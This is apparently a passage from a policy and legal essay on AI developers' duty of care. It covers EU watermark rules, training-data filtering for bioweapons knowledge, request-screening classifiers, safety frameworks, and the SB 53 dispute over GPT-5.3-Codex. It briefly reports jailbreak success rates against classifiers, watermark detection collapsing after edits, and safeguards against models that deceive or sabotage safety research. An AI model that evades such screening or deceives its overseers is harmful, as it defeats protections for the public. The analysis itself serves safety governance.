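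Most other developers waited for a law. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that providers had until 2 December to make older models comply. The duty to tell readers that text is AI-generated is much narrower. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it generally covers only text published to inform the public about certain matters of public interest, and it does not apply if someone with legal responsibility for the publication has properly reviewed the text.

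Anthropic decided in August to watermark new Claude models worldwide, and says the mark has no practical effect on quality or price. OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on 5 October. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that textGrain would be on by default for ChatGPT only in the EU. Businesses elsewhere can switch it on for text they obtain through OpenAI's API. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

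The detector finds the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token psychology passages and 95 percent of those twice as long, at a setting meant to flag 1 percent of unmarked text. Detection drops quickly when the text is edited. In one set of tests with 400-token passages, it fell from 92 percent to 66 percent after changes to a tenth of the words, and to 17 percent after changes to a quarter. *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports better figures for a method that the French developer Mistral published on 2 December, with detection rates of 91 to 95 percent and false alarms on only 0.1 percent of unmarked text, though the two companies ran different tests.

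These results support some of OpenAI's caution in 2024. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. But a limited release with a restricted detector, which OpenAI chose in October 2026, would have answered most of its objections two years earlier. The delay may have had some benefit if the current method is better than the old one.

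Tort law could have done little to make the company act sooner. Unmarked AI-generated text mostly leads to cheating, spam and confusion, and a student who loses a place to a classmate who submitted a chatbot's essay has no physical injury to show a court.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Developers usually train a model on a large collection of text and then teach it not to reveal the dangerous parts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning those parts.

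Researchers compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology and checked every training document against it. More than 90 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. In one version of the filter, a small second model then screened many of the rest to separate dangerous material from ordinary biology. A stricter version discarded every document that contained two or more of the terms.

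Researchers trained several language models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on text with bioweapons-related material removed. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making bioweapons, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The effect of filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood.

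Filtering with the second model took an estimated 0.83 percent as much computing power as training. The share should be smaller for bigger models, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the amount needed for training also depends on the size of the model. For a model ten times as large, trained on the same text, the share would be about 0.08 percent.

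Filtering has drawbacks besides the computing power it requires. The strict filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents because the researchers preferred discarding too much to discarding too little. A model that knows less about viruses is less useful to someone developing a vaccine. The experimental models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and the researchers did not try to make them competitive with the best models of that size. A filter also cannot control what information reaches a model later, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend it as one layer of protection among several.

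Filtering is most valuable for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and change. The scooter company could update Ruth's scooter through her phone, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded or add a safeguard to them. Timing also matters more than it does for most products, because filtering costs under 1 percent of the training bill if it is done before training, and a developer who adds it later has to train the model again.

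Any developer can copy the filtering method, because the researchers released their code and models. In the same month, August 2025, OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight models, gpt-oss. Other developers of open-weight models generally disclose little about what they leave out, so it is hard to tell how many have done the same. A developer that has not could fairly argue that the experimental models were small or that its customers need a model with knowledge of biology, but it could not plausibly argue that filtering is too expensive to run.

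### Screening requests about weapons

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check requests and answers with a separate system called a classifier. In Anthropic's tests, 86 percent of attempts to obtain answers that Claude should refuse succeeded without the company's first "Constitutional Classifiers", compared with 4.4 percent with them. But Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these first classifiers added 23.7 percent to computing costs and made Claude refuse a further 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

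The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 is much cheaper to run, adding about 1 percent to computing costs. A simple check on the model's internal calculations screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. In a month of real use, this system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests. At that rate, a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse about 5,000, compared with some 38,000 under the first version. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts to bypass it.

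This fall in cost changes what the law might require. Under the Hand formula, a small developer could perhaps have justified refusing to pay almost a quarter more for computing in 2025. Refusing to pay 1 percent more in 2026 is much harder to justify, though a developer would still have to build and test a classifier for its own model.

An average refusal rate doesn't show how heavily refusals can burden a few people. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, it deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that a more precise classifier had reduced these diversions by about 85 percent. Professional questions about virology and toxicology still go to the weaker model. The company explained that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

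It was sensible to have the safeguard in place before releasing the new model. Many students and doctors put up with unnecessary refusals for a while, but nobody had the model without the safeguard. When a company launches first and adds the safeguard when it is convenient, other people suffer the harm caused by its hurry.

Other developers of closed models also screen requests, although Anthropic has published unusually full figures. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that screening is often impossible for open-weight models because the developer does not see how people use them. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has more reason to filter the training data.

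### Do a developer's promises define reasonable care?

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on which safeguards they will apply when a model reaches given levels of capability. If a developer releases a model without a promised safeguard and someone is hurt, the broken promise might help the injured person's case in court.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States. Courts consider an industry's standards when deciding what reasonable care requires, and since the case of the tugs without radios, a company cannot excuse carelessness by showing that it is common in its industry. Their main example is guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, which suggests that developers have a plan to halt a system whose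 risks are unacceptable. They conclude that a developer without such a plan has breached its duty of care and would be liable for any damage that follows.

That argument goes too far, because the agency calls its framework voluntary and lets developers adapt it to their needs, and a plaintiff would still have to prove that the missing plan caused the injury. But a weaker version is sound, especially when the framework is the developer's own. A developer that has stated in its framework that a model with certain abilities needs a certain safeguard can hardly claim that it did not foresee the danger or thought the safeguard impracticable.

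One objection to holding developers liable for breaking their safety commitments is that it punishes those that promise most. A developer that publishes forty pages of commitments exposes itself to claims that a rival with no commitments would avoid. Lawyers would then advise their clients to promise less, or to write so vaguely that nobody could prove a breach. Kentucky's highest court had a similar worry when it declined to make companies liable for incomplete voluntary recalls.

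Courts judge every developer by what a reasonable developer would have done, so one company's promise is also evidence about its rivals. If three leading developers say that a model able to help with weapons needs screening, a fourth will struggle to persuade a jury that screening is unreasonable, even if it has never promised anything. Ball expects leading firms' practices to become a benchmark in much this way. American courts also generally treat a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care rather than as the legal standard, so a jury can find that a developer promised more than the law required.

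This answers most of the objection, though jurors will probably still be harder on a company that broke a written promise. Ball proposes a reward to balance that risk. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that meet a high standard of care, and certification would protect those developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. Victims of misuse would lose their claim against the developer, so the arrangement would be worthwhile only if certification prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits does.

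### SB 53 and the release of GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks for catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, and penalties can run into millions of dollars.

The first public dispute under the law began within weeks. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's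 new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and its internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own.

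OpenAI may well have intended this reading from the start, but it should have clarified the framework before the release, when nobody could suspect it of choosing a reading to suit its schedule. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, so its evidence was less solid than its conclusion. If a developer cannot measure the condition that triggers a safeguard, a doubtful result is a reason to apply the safeguard unless doing so is very burdensome, which OpenAI did not argue.

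The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked. Nobody claimed to have been injured, so an ordinary negligence suit was not available. SB 53 can still apply because breaching the framework is itself a violation, much as a car maker breaks federal law by reporting a defect late even if no one has crashed.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law as requiring companies to adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it and not violate it, while leaving them free to change it. A developer with a weak framework can therefore fully comply. The law covers only catastrophes, so it does not apply to watermarks or to safeguards for suicidal teenagers. But if a developer promises in its framework to have a safeguard at a certain level of capability, and reaches that level before the safeguard is ready, it must finish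 the safeguard, hold back the model or openly change the promise.

### Competition as an excuse

A company can lose customers by being the first to adopt a safety fix, such as a watermark. Suppose two chatbot companies have 100 million users each. If only one adds a watermark, 10 million of its users switch to the other. If both add one, each loses 2 million users, who give up chatbots. A company that acts alone therefore loses five times as many users as it would if both acted, so each has a reason to wait for the other.

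The loss is real for the company, but a court or a moral critic should not count all of it as a burden, because the 10 million users who switch still have a chatbot and the rival gains their business. The watermark is also still useful, since the other 90 million users continue to produce marked text. The company would have a much better excuse if the loss threatened to put it out of business, or if nearly everyone whose text needed a mark switched.

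Someone planning an attack has a strong reason to choose a model that does not screen requests for weapons help, so a developer that adopts screening alone may prevent less harm than it would expect from its tests. But few ordinary customers would leave over a 1 percent rise in computing costs and one wrong refusal in 2,000 harmless requests. A developer acting alone also prevents more harm if it has the most capable model, because a would-be attacker who goes elsewhere gets less help.

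A shared standard removes the disadvantage of being the first company to adopt a safety measure. The EU's marking law applies to all providers that serve its market, and a voluntary code sets out practical steps for complying with it. The code has around 190 signatories, according to Anthropic. Competitors can also share the technology. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that it would put Google's SynthID watermark in its images.

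Private agreements are riskier. Ball warns that developers who exchange safety information directly may break antitrust law, which bars competitors from colluding, and suggests that a government or an independent body pass the information between them. Rivals could face the same problem if they agreed among themselves to adopt a feature their customers disliked.

A standard also needs to cover detection. Each company's key detects only that company's watermark, so a teacher checking an essay would need a detector from every developer. A study for the European Commission (2026) therefore judged marking techniques partly by whether a single detector could work for all of them, and found the existing techniques promising.

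In the EU, OpenAI can no longer argue that a watermark would drive its users to rivals without one. Elsewhere, it still leaves the watermark off by default, saying that a regional launch lets it learn from real use. Anthropic chose to watermark worldwide partly because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. If Claude loses few customers in the United States, OpenAI's earlier fear of losing users will look exaggerated, and OpenAI will find it harder to justify leaving the watermark off by default there.
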